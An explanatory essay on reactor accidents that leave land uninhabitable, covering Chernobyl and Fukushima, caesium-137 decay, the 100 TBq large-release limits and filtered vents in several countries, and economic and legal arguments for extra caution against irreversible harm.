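# Accidents that leave land uninhabitable, and why regulators treat them differently from other industrial accidents

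## How an accident can close land, and how accident risk is usually judged

Most industrial accidents do their harm quickly. When a gas tank explodes at a chemical works, people die, but the fire is out within days, the owner can clear the wreckage, and neighbours whose homes are still standing can return. A smaller number of accidents release radioactive or poisonous material that settles on the ground and stays there. Few people or none die at the time, but the authorities empty the surrounding district, and residents may wait years or decades to return. Some never do. Regulators have to decide how much effort to put into preventing each sort of accident, and the two are hard to compare on a single scale because explosions kill people, while contamination mainly forces them from their homes.

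In engineering, a failure mode is a way a system can go wrong, together with the kind of harm that follows. A nuclear power station has many failure modes. For example, a steam pipe can burst and scald a worker, as in a coal plant. The fuel can also melt and release radioactive material, which can close land.

How long people stay away also matters a lot. Evacuation moves people out for hours or days during an emergency, while relocation moves them out for a year or more because the land stays contaminated. In *Development of an Updated Societal-Risk Goal for Nuclear Power Safety*, Bier, Corradini and colleagues (2014) chose the one-year threshold as part of a simple measure of how badly a reactor accident disrupts a society. They accepted that even a short evacuation can injure or kill people, especially the elderly, but judged the overall disruption to be minimal if nearly everyone can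 soon return to normal life. After a year away, businesses have closed and families have had to find new jobs, homes and schools.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Most of the evidence on closed land comes from two reactor accidents. Describing them requires two measurements, activity and dose. Activity is the number of atoms in a material that decay each second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion decays per second. Dose is the radiation a person receives, weighted by the harm it is likely to do and measured in millisieverts (mSv). The average person in Britain gets 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, according to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026). The material that matters most for land is caesium-137, a product of nuclear fission that escapes easily from molten fuel and has a half-life of about 30 years.

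On 26 April 1986, operators lost control of the chain reaction in a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Power surged, and the explosion that followed destroyed the reactor and its building, as *Comparison of the accident process, radioactivity release and ground contamination* describes. The reactor had no containment (a sealed structure that holds radioactive material in if the fuel melts), so the core lay open to the air. Large releases continued for ten days. Roughly five times as much caesium-137 escaped as later did at Fukushima, which puts the total in the tens of thousands of TBq. The explosion killed two workers, and radiation sickness killed 27 firemen and other emergency workers over the next three months, by the count in *Management of Casualties from Radiation Events*. Bier and colleagues estimate that the authorities moved roughly 350,000 people out of parts of Belarus,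 Russia and Ukraine.

The accident at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's east coast, began with the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, which killed more than 20,000 people, according to UNIS Vienna, a United Nations information service. The plant lost both its outside power and its own backup, which left the reactors without cooling, and the fuel in three of the six melted. *Levels and effects of radiation exposure due to the accident*, by UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, estimates that between 6,000 and 20,000 TBq of caesium-137 reached the air. This was 1% to 3% of what the three reactors held, because their containments kept most of it in. About four fifths of the release blew over the Pacific.

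The Japanese government ordered everyone within 3 km to leave late on 11 March, and everyone within 20 km the next day. From April it also evacuated districts farther out where a person might receive more than 20 mSv within a year. It called this "deliberate evacuation", although for many of those people it became relocation. The number of people evacuated is less certain. Bier and colleagues count 134,000 in the first evacuation and another 354,000 from the ring between roughly 20 and 30 km, for a total of nearly 500,000. UNSCEAR's chronology does not support that total, because residents of the outer ring were ordered to stay indoors and, ten days later, advised to leave voluntarily. A better measure of the relocation is Bier and colleagues' figure of about 150,000 people still unable to go home after two years.

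### How fallout closes land

Where fallout lands depends largely on the weather. Particles in dry air settle slowly (dry deposition), while rain and snow wash them out in much larger amounts (wet deposition). On 15 March 2011 a large release from one of the Fukushima reactors drifted south-west, turned towards the north-north-west and met rain, which left a strip of heavily contaminated ground reaching well past the 20 km circle that the government had already evacuated. At Chernobyl the wind and rain changed repeatedly over the ten days of releases, and *External Cesium-137 doses to humans from soil* describes the pattern of contamination within 100 km of the plant as highly irregular.

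Bier and colleagues simulated accidents at five American reactor sites, running each one through the real weather of 24 different dates. They counted the people who would receive more than 20 mSv in the first year, the level at which US guidelines call for relocation. For the most severe accident they modelled at a populous site on the eastern seashore, changing only the weather made a large difference: fewer than 700,000 people would have to move in half of the weather conditions, and more than a million in a quarter of them.

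Caesium on the ground gives off gamma rays, which pass through walls and people, so anyone who lives there receives a dose by being at home. UNSCEAR found that exposure from the ground made up the largest share of the Japanese population's total dose over every period it examined, from the first year to a whole lifetime.

Contaminated food adds to the dose, sometimes greatly. Radioactive iodine, which has a half-life of only eight days, passes from grass to cows to milk and collects in the thyroid gland. After Chernobyl, the authorities failed to warn many rural families not to drink their milk, and thyroid cancer rose among people exposed as children. Caesium enters crops through the roots for much longer. Many soils bind it tightly, but the sandy and peaty soils in parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine do not, so plants there kept taking it up. Land can therefore be unfit for farming even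 where people can safely live. In Japan, the Fukushima accident came early in the growing season and most cattle were kept in barns rather than grazed, which helped limit the contamination of food.

How long does the ground stay closed? Decay alone gives a simple answer. Suppose that a person living in some village would receive 20 mSv a year, all of it from caesium-137, and that the authorities want to wait until the figure is 1 mSv, the usual limit on what a nuclear plant may add to the dose of a member of the public in normal running. The dose rate halves every 30 years, so after *t* years it is

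20 × (1/2)^(*t*/30) mSv a year.

The dose falls to 10 mSv after 30 years, 5 after 60, 2.5 after 90 and 1.25 after 120. It reaches 1 mSv after about 130 years (*t* = 30 × log₂(20)).

Real doses fall much faster than this at first, partly because reactors also release caesium-134, which has a half-life of about two years. If caesium-134 supplied half of the 20 mSv in the village, nearly all of that half would be gone within a decade, and the wait for 1 mSv would drop from 130 years to about 100. Weathering also lowers doses, because rain rinses caesium off roofs and roads and carries some of it down into the soil, where the earth above it absorbs part of the radiation. Remediation, which means work to lower contamination or exposure, can reduce doses further, for instance by removing topsoil.

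UNSCEAR's dose estimates show how much radioactive decay and rain can together reduce exposure. In the parts of Fukushima Prefecture that stayed inhabited, the average person received about 2 mSv in the first year and will receive about 7 mSv over a lifetime. If the first year's dose had declined only as fast as caesium-137 decays, that person would have passed 7 mSv in less than four years. The comparison is rough because some of the first-year dose came from short-lived iodine, but iodine can't explain such a large gap. The decline slows once the caesium-134 has decayed and rain has had most of its effect, because the remaining caesium-137 has a half-life of 30 years. The date when people may return has also depended on government decisions.

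### How regulators judge accident risk

Regulators ordinarily judge whether a plant is safe enough by its expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the accidents that might happen. They cannot look at the worst case alone, because almost any large installation has a terrible one. A chemical works with a one in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10 people has an expected harm of 0.01 deaths a year. So does a plant with a one in a million chance each year of killing 10,000. By this measure the two are equally dangerous, and much of the argument about rare disasters is about whether they should count as equal.

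For radiation, the analyst first estimates how many deaths the doses will cause. Regulators do this with the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is free of risk.

Analysts can then account for deaths in two ways. Individual risk is the chance that one person, usually a hypothetical resident or worker at a particular location, dies from an accident in a given year. Societal risk is the risk of harm to many people at once. A remote plant and a plant beside a city may pose the same individual risk to their nearest neighbours but very different societal risks.

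In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, Britain's national regulator of workplace safety, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how it reaches decisions and gives figures for both individual and societal risk. It considers a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below one in a million a year, it regards the risk as very low and would not usually press for further reductions. For societal risk, it proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from a study of the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where ministers judged the risk, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE warns against applying it to very different hazards.

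For the wide range of risks between unacceptable and negligible, regulators also consider cost. Cost-benefit analysis puts a money value on the harm that a safety measure would prevent and compares it with the cost of the measure. For example, a device might cost £1 million and prevent an average of 0.01 deaths a year for 40 years, or 0.4 deaths in all. If the analyst values a prevented death at £2 million, the benefit is £800,000, so on a plain comparison the device is not worth installing.

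British law favours safety more than that. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a duty the nuclear industry calls ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court judgment that HSE still quotes in its guidance, an employer is excused from averting a risk only if the money, time and trouble needed are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. A cost one quarter above the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion, so the operator in the example would very likely have to fit the device. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's guidance for hazardous installations, includes both individual and societal risk in the comparison.

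No statute defines how large a disproportion must be to count as gross. In March 2026 the UK government announced that it would write a definition into law for the nuclear industry, because it was concerned that operators and regulators had become too cautious. The United States has had a similar principle for radiation, "as low as reasonably achievable". It requires operators to stay below fixed dose limits and to keep trying to reduce doses further, as Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, proposed removing that principle from its rules and using a graded approach to manage doses below the limits.

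These methods do not handle lost land well. HSE sets its limits in terms of deaths, so they do not cover an accident that empties a district but kills nobody. A cost-benefit analysis can include the cost of houses, farms and moving, but someone has to decide which other losses to include and how to value them. HSE concedes that there are no generally agreed weights for some of the things people care about most, such as "the fear of affecting future generations in an irreversible way".

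Some people want a separate limit on lasting loss of land, alongside the limits on deaths. Economists and others have developed theories about whether irreversible harm deserves more caution than its expected size would suggest. Those who favour weighing costs against benefits reply that land has a value like anything else, and that a regulator who treats its loss as special will overspend on preventing it. Others think fear of radiation makes the rules too strict and keeps people out of places where they could safely live. Still others would base the rules on how long the harm lasts instead of singling out nuclear power, so a chemical works whose poisons stay in the soil for generations would face the same demands as a reactor.

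## The view that lasting loss of land needs a limit of its own

Several nuclear regulators already have a separate limit on lasting loss of land. They start from the fact that evacuation protects people but not land. Suppose a damaged reactor holds its radioactive material for two days and then releases it. If everyone nearby has left by then, the release may kill nobody, and the plant could satisfy a strict limit on deaths. But as much caesium would settle on the houses and fields as if everyone had stayed.

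Some regulators concentrate on large *early* releases, which reach people before they can get away. The timing makes little difference to the land. According to *Probabilistic Safety Goals for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bengtsson, Holmberg and colleagues, 2011), a Nordic study for the Swedish regulator, a limit meant only to prevent quick deaths from radiation sickness would be about 1,000 TBq of caesium-137. Sweden chose a limit of 100 TBq to prevent long-term restrictions on land use.

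### Sweden's limit and the filtered vents

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment held and little radioactive material escaped, but other countries had to consider what would happen if one of their own reactors melted. *Risk analyses of the Ringhals plants* recounts that in 1981 the Swedish government asked how much radioactive material its reactors might release in an accident and whether they needed filters.

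In February 1986, two months before Chernobyl, the Swedish government decided that every reactor had to be able to go through a core melt without casualties and without "ground contamination of significance to the population", according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden's Tenth National Report under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025). An operator meets this requirement by releasing at most 0.1% of the caesium-134 and caesium-137 in a core that produces 1,800 MW of heat, about a third of which becomes electricity, and by limiting other important radioactive materials to the same extent. For caesium-137, the limit is roughly 100 TBq.

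The 1,800 MW core is a reference size, so a larger reactor may release only a smaller share of its caesium. *Method for consequence calculations for severe accidents* (1987), a study of the large Forsmark 3 reactor, assumed a release of 0.06% and treated it as equivalent to 0.1% at the Barsebäck plant.

To meet the limit, the operators installed filtered vents. When a core melts, steam and gas build up inside the containment and may eventually burst it. Opening a vent relieves the pressure but also lets radioactive material out. In the design now in use at all operating Swedish reactors, the gas first bubbles through many small nozzles in a pool of water. The water traps particles, and chemicals in it retain the iodine. One of the two lines into the filter is closed only by a disk that breaks at a set pressure, so it works even if the power is out and the operators do nothing.

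The filter must let through no more than one part in 500, which is not quite enough on its own. If 100 TBq is 0.1% of the caesium-137 in an 1,800 MW core, the whole core holds about 100,000 TBq, and 200 TBq would escape if all of it reached the filter. To keep the release to 100 TBq, at least half of the caesium has to stay in the containment. Some of it settles there anyway, and the operators also installed independent water sprays there.

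Switzerland also required filtered vents, and linked each part of the requirement to a particular harm. According to Prohaska's *Containment Filtered Venting*, a Swiss filter must reduce airborne particles, which carry the caesium, by a factor of 1,000 to prevent or limit long-term contamination of the ground. The factor for gaseous iodine is only 100, and its purpose is to limit thyroid doses and avoid a short-term evacuation. The filter therefore has to be ten times better at stopping the material that closes land for decades. Even if the entire caesium-137 content of an 1,800 MW core reached the filter, a factor of 1,000 would limit the release to 100 TBq.

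A filter helps only if the gas goes through it, and there is some doubt that it would in Sweden. In most of the country's boiling water reactors, molten fuel would fall into a deep pool of water below the reactor vessel, an approach few reactors elsewhere use. The water would cool the fuel, but the contact might also set off a steam explosion, and if the explosion broke the containment, gas could escape without passing through the filter. The regulator and the operators have been studying the problem since the 1980s, and the Government of Sweden still lists steam explosions among the questions that need more work.

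After Fukushima, Lars Högberg, a former head of the Swedish nuclear regulator, gave reactor safety two essential objectives in *Root Causes and Impacts of Severe Accidents at Large Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). The first is to prevent severe core damage, even when a very unlikely event starts the accident. Because cores may melt anyway, the second is to prevent large-scale, long-lived contamination of the ground by limiting releases of caesium and similar materials to below about 100 TBq.

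Högberg traces Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima to poor safety management and a poor safety culture, in government as well as in the industry. If this is right, it is a good reason not to rely on prevention alone, because a badly run organisation can weaken several safeguards at once and is also likely to underestimate how often they will fail. A vent that opens by itself depends less on good management during an accident, although someone must still have built and maintained it properly.

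### The rules in Canada, Finland, Sweden and Japan

Regulators in other countries adopted the Swedish amount, usually together with a large release frequency, the estimated chance per reactor per year of a release above that amount.

| Country | What counts as a large release | Highest permitted frequency, per reactor | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Over 100 TBq of caesium-137, or any release that requires long-term relocation | One in a million a year | To limit risk to society and the environment |
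| Finland | Over 100 TBq of caesium-137 | One in two million a year | No acute health effects and no long-term restrictions on extensive areas of land or water |
| Sweden | Over about 100 TBq of caesium-137 | None in the government's decision; operators chose one in 10 million a year as a target | No casualties and no significant ground contamination |
| Japan | Over 100 TBq of caesium-137 | About one in a million a year | To limit contamination of the environment |

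Canada's rule separates short absences from long ones most clearly. In *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities, Version 2* (2023), the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) limits the frequency of two kinds of release from new reactors. A "small" release requires temporary evacuation or contains more than 1,000 TBq of iodine-131, and its frequency must be below one in 100,000 a year. A "large" release requires long-term relocation or contains more than 100 TBq of caesium-137, and its frequency must be below one in a million a year. The choice of isotopes follows from their half-lives, which are eight days for iodine-131 and 30 years for caesium-137.

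In effect, the CNSC treats one relocation as seriously as ten evacuations. This weighting does not follow from its broader goals, which concern only risks to "life and health". The Canadian rules cover land through their definition of a large release. The rule does not apply to reactors that the CNSC first licensed before 2014 unless their licence conditions include it.

Finland's 1991 rule limits caesium-137 and requires that, from three months after the accident, the combined fallout of all other materials be no more hazardous than the permitted caesium. By then almost all the iodine has decayed, so the test covers only lasting harm. Kim and Kim (2018), in *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants*, found that Finland still used the same amount and frequency. The frequency is a strict requirement for new plants and a target for existing ones.

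Kim and Kim also list one in 10 million a year as Sweden's goal. But according to Bengtsson and colleagues, the operators set that figure for themselves in the 1980s and nobody has strictly enforced it. The binding part of the Swedish rule is the government's 1986 decision, which requires the operator to assume that the core has melted and show that the release stays within the limit.

Japan was the last to adopt the limit. Before the Fukushima accident, its Nuclear Safety Commission had proposed a limit on how often a containment may fail. In 2013 the new Nuclear Regulation Authority added the goal for releases above 100 TBq because it wanted its safety goals to cover environmental contamination as well as deaths. The goal does not cover releases caused by terrorist attacks.

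### From a Swiss proposal to the Vienna Declaration

In 2014 Switzerland tried to turn the principle into international law by proposing an amendment to Article 18 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the main treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants. The amendment would have required designers to avoid releases that cause long-term contamination outside the site, and countries to apply the same objective when upgrading existing plants.

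The United States, which has no comparable rule, objected. Ratification was another obstacle, because three quarters of the parties would have had to ratify the amendment before it took effect, and it would then have bound only the parties that ratified it.

In February 2015 the parties settled for the *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published. In its preamble they recall their earlier conclusion that, because of "the displacement of people and the land contamination" after an accident, every national regulator should look for ways to prevent severe accidents and reduce their effects. Under the first principle, designers of new plants should aim to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid early radioactive releases and any release large enough to require long-term protective measures. Owners of existing plants should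 make "reasonably practicable" improvements towards the same objective.

The declaration specifies no amount or frequency, and its principles are to guide countries "as appropriate". Countries report on their progress, and the other parties review the reports. Sweden, for example, cites its filtered vents and the separate emergency cooling systems that its regulator ordered after Fukushima, which can run for 72 hours without outside power or seawater.

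The European Union had already gone further with its nuclear safety directive of July 2014 (2014/87/Euratom), which is binding on member states. New plants must be designed with the objective of avoiding early releases that leave too little time for emergency measures, and large releases that would require protective measures that could not be limited in area or time. The description of large releases fits lasting loss of land fairly well. For older plants, the objective is a reference point for reasonably practicable improvements. The directive leaves numerical limits to national regulators.

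Regulators often express the same aim as "practical elimination". Under the IAEA's safety standards, a dangerous condition is practically eliminated if it is physically impossible, or if the designer can say with high confidence that it is extremely unlikely. Removing a large pipe from a design, for instance, makes it impossible for that pipe to burst. Most of the ways a containment might fail are harder to rule out, so the designer has to argue that they are extremely unlikely.

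### How much land 100 TBq can close

Kim and Kim report one justification for the amount, which is that the fallout would be small if 100 TBq spread over 100 square km. The arithmetic does not bear this out. A hundred TBq is 10¹⁴ decays a second (becquerels, or Bq), and 100 square km is 10⁸ square metres, so each square metre would receive

10¹⁴ / 10⁸ = 10⁶ Bq, or 1,000 kBq.

Ukraine's 1991 law required people to leave land with more than 555 kBq of caesium-137 per square metre. By that standard, the whole 100 square km would have to be emptied. *The Severe Reactor Accidents of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, and Fukushima* divides the land that Chernobyl contaminated into bands. About 3,000 square km received more than 1,500 kBq per square metre, and another 7,200 square km received between 600 and 1,500. Land with 1,000 kBq per square metre would fall in the second band.

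Fallout does not spread evenly. Bengtsson and colleagues simulated a release of 100 TBq of caesium-137, with the caesium-134 that would accompany it, from the Finnish nuclear site at Olkiluoto on the Baltic coast, under the range of weather measured there. They assumed that nobody moved away or stopped eating local food, and calculated the area where a person's dose over 30 years would exceed a given level. The worst weather in the table would affect only one release in 200.

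| Source of the dose | Average dose over 30 years | Area in average weather | Area in the worst weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation from the ground | Over 1 mSv a year | 8 square km | 40 square km |
| Radiation from the ground | Over 10 mSv a year | 0.2 square km | 3 square km |
| Local milk, release in the growing season | Over 1 mSv a year | 80 square km | 350 square km |
| Local milk, release outside the growing season | Over 1 mSv a year | 1 square km | 7 square km |

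These areas are much smaller than the even spread would suggest, probably because most of the caesium drifts on and settles thinly over a long distance. Even so, a release exactly at the limit could leave several square kilometres where a government might not let people live, and a much larger area where it would have to ban milk for a time. The Finnish rule's wording is accurate here, because it rules out long-term restrictions only on *extensive* areas.

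Kim and Kim simulated releases from a large reactor in South Korea and got a more reassuring result. After a release of 100 TBq, the dose from radiation on the ground stayed below 10 mSv over four days in most places. A release of 1,000 TBq pushed several areas above that level, at which American guidelines recommend sheltering or evacuation. This is weak evidence about lasting loss of land, because four days is too short to show whether people could live somewhere for years. The simulation also used a single average wind and no rain, although rain produced the worst contamination at Fukushima.

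Real accidents have far exceeded the limit. UNSCEAR estimates that Fukushima released 6,000 to 20,000 TBq, which is 60 to 200 times the limit of 100 TBq. *The externalities of energy production* quotes a higher range, 11,600 to 36,700 TBq. The limit applies to each reactor, and three melted down at Fukushima, so a fairer comparison is with 300 TBq. The release was still at least 20 times that amount.

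*Modelling the effective dose to a population from fallout* puts the caesium-137 that fell on Sweden after Chernobyl at 4,250 TBq, or 5% of the total released. The total was therefore about 85,000 TBq, 850 times the 100 TBq limit. Sweden received more than 40 times as much caesium as one of its own reactors may release, yet it did not have to evacuate any district, because the fallout was scattered along hundreds of kilometres of the east coast. The amount released is only a rough guide to how much land an accident will close, but an accident that stays within the limit should close between a few square kilometres and a few tens, whereas Chernobyl contaminated thousands.

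### Whether anyone can show that a large release is so rare

The operating record is too short to confirm a frequency of one in a million a year, so the evidence for that target has to come from calculation. The world's roughly 440 power reactors would need more than 2,000 years to accumulate a million reactor-years, and the total so far is roughly 20,000. If every reactor had met the Canadian limit, the chance of even one large release in that time would have been about 2%, but two accidents have caused large releases. They do not prove that new reactors will miss the target, because both involved old designs and the Chernobyl reactor had no containment.

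Analysts calculate the frequency by multiplying the chances of each step in an accident. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 100 years and has two backup generators, each of which fails one time in 30. Both fail about one time in 900, so the core melts about once in 90,000 years. If the containment or its filter then fails one time in 10, a large release happens about once in 900,000 years, which is close to the Canadian limit.

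The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. If one power loss in 100 is caused by a flood that also disables both generators, the chance that both fail rises from about one in 900 to about one in 90, and the estimated frequency of a large release rises tenfold. Something similar happened at Fukushima, where the tsunami disabled the backup supplies of several reactors at once.

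The results of Swedish risk models can depend heavily on how analysts treat such shared failures. Bengtsson and colleagues compared versions of the model for the Forsmark 1 reactor. In the 1994 version, failures of several components from a common cause contributed 50% of the estimated frequency of core damage. In the 2000 version they contributed 97%, largely because the analysts had changed how they modelled such failures. Two other reactors, Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3, are nearly identical, but different teams analysed them and got very different results. The estimates for Swedish plants have also exceeded the operators' own targets for most of the time since the operators set them.

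Other official documents advise similar caution. *Hinkley Point C* (2013), a review of a planned British plant by Austria's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, treats calculated probabilities of rare events as indicative only. The CNSC warns that adding up the estimates for equipment failures, earthquakes, floods and other hazards can mislead, because analysts often make deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the external hazards. If the total exceeds the limit, the CNSC wants those assumptions examined before anyone draws conclusions. That is sensible, although it also makes it easier for an applicant to dispute an unwelcome result.

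Regulators who use these frequencies mostly accept the criticism and defend a more modest use of them. Bengtsson and colleagues describe an international survey of 13 nuclear safety organisations and six utilities. Most countries treat the frequencies as targets for operating plants, and the operator of a plant that misses one has to find out why and look for improvements. More than half of the respondents described changes that operators had made to plants to meet the criteria. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten can still show that one pump or one flood accounts for most of the risk. This defence is weaker for new plants. The respondents who addressed the question agreed that a new plant that missed the target would be refused an operating licence, so the decision may depend on a number that nobody can verify.

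A better reply is that the limit on land need not depend on frequency. The Swedish government required its operators to assume a core melt and install equipment to contain it, and engineers can test a filter in a way that they cannot test a frequency of one in a million. Similarly, under the IAEA's guidance on practical elimination, a low calculated probability is not enough by itself, and the designer must also show which features of the plant prevent the release. Probability still matters to some extent, because somebody has to decide which ways of bypassing the filter are too unlikely to guard against.

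### Why 100 TBq and not some other amount

The 100 TBq limit is a round fraction of the caesium in one size of reactor and does not mark a physical boundary between usable and unusable land. A release of 90 TBq in heavy rain could close more land than one of 200 TBq that blows out to sea. Under a single threshold, a release of 101 TBq also counts the same as one of 85,000 TBq. Bengtsson and colleagues consider a single criterion too crude and describe an alternative proposal, worked out for a typical Japanese site, in which a release ten times larger has to be about ten times rarer.

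The limit also looks very strict if judged by deaths alone. Bengtsson and colleagues calculated the yearly risk of fatal cancer for a person living 1 km from Olkiluoto, using Finland's permitted frequency and a somewhat larger release than 100 TBq of caesium-137. The risk was about one in 100 million, a hundred times lower than the one in a million they took as a reasonable safety goal for an individual. Supporters of a separate limit can accept this result, because they argue that a plant can easily meet a goal for deaths and still threaten the land around it. But they have to justify the extra strictness by the value of the land and of the lives people lead there.

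Regulators have a practical reason to set a fixed amount, because a designer can work with it. To predict how much land an accident would close, an analyst has to model the weather, the farms and the people around the plant as well as the accident itself. Bengtsson and colleagues judge the uncertainties in modelling these surroundings to be considerably larger than those in estimating the release. With a limit in TBq, the analyst only has to estimate how much radioactive material would escape the containment. The CNSC's definition keeps that advantage for most purposes, but also counts a release below 100 TBq as large if it would force people to relocate.

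## The argument that irreversible harm calls for extra caution

Land may warrant stricter protection than a limit on deaths would require because its loss is irreversible. Harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would be prohibitively expensive or take a very long time. In the 1970s economists worked out why it can be right to hold back from a project that does such harm, even when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. They were thinking of the deliberate destruction of forests and wilderness, not of accidents.

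### The value of waiting to learn

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied projects with uncertain environmental costs. Their example was a redwood forest that could be kept for recreation or opened to logging. If the government waits, it can still allow logging later, but if it allows logging now, it can't undo the decision when it discovers that the forest was worth more standing. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road that would cut through public forests around Paris. He showed that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

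Suppose a project pays 10 in the first period and has equal chances of gaining 20 or losing 40 in the second. Everyone learns which just before the second period begins.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now, with no way back | 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 40 | 0 |
| Wait, and go ahead only if the news is good | ½ × 20 | 10 |
| Go ahead now, and undo the project if the news is bad | 10 + ½ × 20 | 20 |

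A planner who compared only starting the project now with never starting it would find both worth 0 and have no reason to prefer either. Waiting is better than both, because it gives up the first payment of 10 but avoids any chance of losing 40. If the project can be undone, there is no reason to wait.

Economists call the value of the information gained by waiting the quasi-option value. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting when the planner expects to learn something, minus the value of waiting when the planner does not. In the example, waiting is worth 10 to a planner who expects to learn. A planner who will never learn more faces an average result of −10 in the second period, so would not go ahead then either, and waiting is worth 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 10 − 0 = 10. This value does not depend on a dislike of risk, because Arrow and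 Fisher's planner cares only about averages, as Graham-Tomasi (1993) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*.

The theory allows irreversible projects when the early benefits are large enough. If the first payment were 25 instead of 10, going ahead at once would be worth 15 and waiting would still be worth 10, so the planner should go ahead. The first payment has to exceed 20 to justify starting now, whereas 10 would be enough if there were nothing to learn. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote the original article's statement that irreversibility reduces the benefits, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

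According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, the argument for extra caution applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible, and waiting will bring information, since otherwise there is nothing to gain from delay. The original proofs also assumed either an all-or-nothing choice or benefits that rise in proportion to the size of the project. Economists have disagreed about how often the result holds without those assumptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than most had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another.

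There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary factors, such as the forests' value to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues found a much bigger effect when they asked 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa. The chance to learn more before committing was worth over three quarters of what people would pay on average for the improvement. However, the sample was small, and cleaning up a lake is a very different kind of decision from licensing a reactor.

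### Precaution against irreversible and catastrophic harm

Outside economics, the same concern usually appears as the precautionary principle, which has milder and stronger versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing threats of "serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The stronger Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry it out.

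In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejected the strong version of the principle because almost every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. He thinks the strong version seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel losses more keenly than gains they never receive, and they tend to focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is.

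In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposed two narrower precautionary principles. One, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is. They should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for the right to buy a share at a fixed price. This principle turns quasi-option value into a rule for governments. Sunstein applies it mainly to global warming, where moderate cuts in emissions now would make it cheaper to stop the warming if it turns out to be worse than expected.

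The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against the worst outcomes, whether or not they are irreversible. Sunstein gives three grounds for it. People sometimes fail to see that even an unlikely catastrophe can have a large expected harm. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. Sometimes nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe.

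Only the last of these is a reason to depart from expected harm. The other two are reasons to calculate it properly and act on it. Without probabilities, a regulator can't calculate expected harm and needs another rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Reactor accidents fall somewhere between known and unknown probabilities, because analysts estimate their frequency but, as the Swedish risk models showed, not very reliably.

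The principle also applies more clearly to very large releases than to smaller ones. An accident like Chernobyl could reasonably be called a catastrophe, but a release of 100 TBq, which might close a few square kilometres, could not. Concern about catastrophe is therefore a better argument for making very large releases almost impossible than for setting the limit at 100 TBq. Sunstein adds that removing the worst case sometimes causes far more serious problems than it solves.

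### What is lost when a home district closes

Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a loss irreversible. One is lost flexibility, where later decision makers can no longer choose differently when they know more. The other is the loss of something unique, which people value differently from money and which money does not replace. He thinks the first meaning best fits climate change and that the extinction of a species is the clearest case of the second.

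If an accident closes a residential district for a century, lost flexibility is only part of the damage. People can eventually farm or build there again, once enough caesium has decayed. There is also less to discover there in the meantime than in a wild forest. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, describe a wild relative of corn that botanists found in a remote part of Mexico where development was planned. The plant grows back every year without replanting, and Fisher and Krutilla estimated that a successful hybrid might save American farmers around $4 billion annually. A forest may hold many surprises like that, but an ordinary district of houses and rice fields probably holds few, and its residents already know fairly well what it is worth to them.

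The harm is better described as the loss of something unique. Someone who is 40 when the district closes will not live to see it reopen, and neither will the neighbours. Their grandchildren will have grown up elsewhere. Newcomers can settle the land a century later, when the ground has recovered from the caesium, but they will not restore the community that left. Some environmental philosophers similarly argue that an artificial watercourse is no substitute for a wild river, because people value the river partly for its origins and history.

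American law also treats very long harms much like permanent ones. In a 1987 case about oil exploration in Alaska, the Supreme Court said that environmental injury is often "permanent or at least of long duration", called such injury irreparable, and said that money can seldom make up for it. Sunstein considers the Court's generalisation too simple, but reads the remark about money as recognising that some losses are different in kind.

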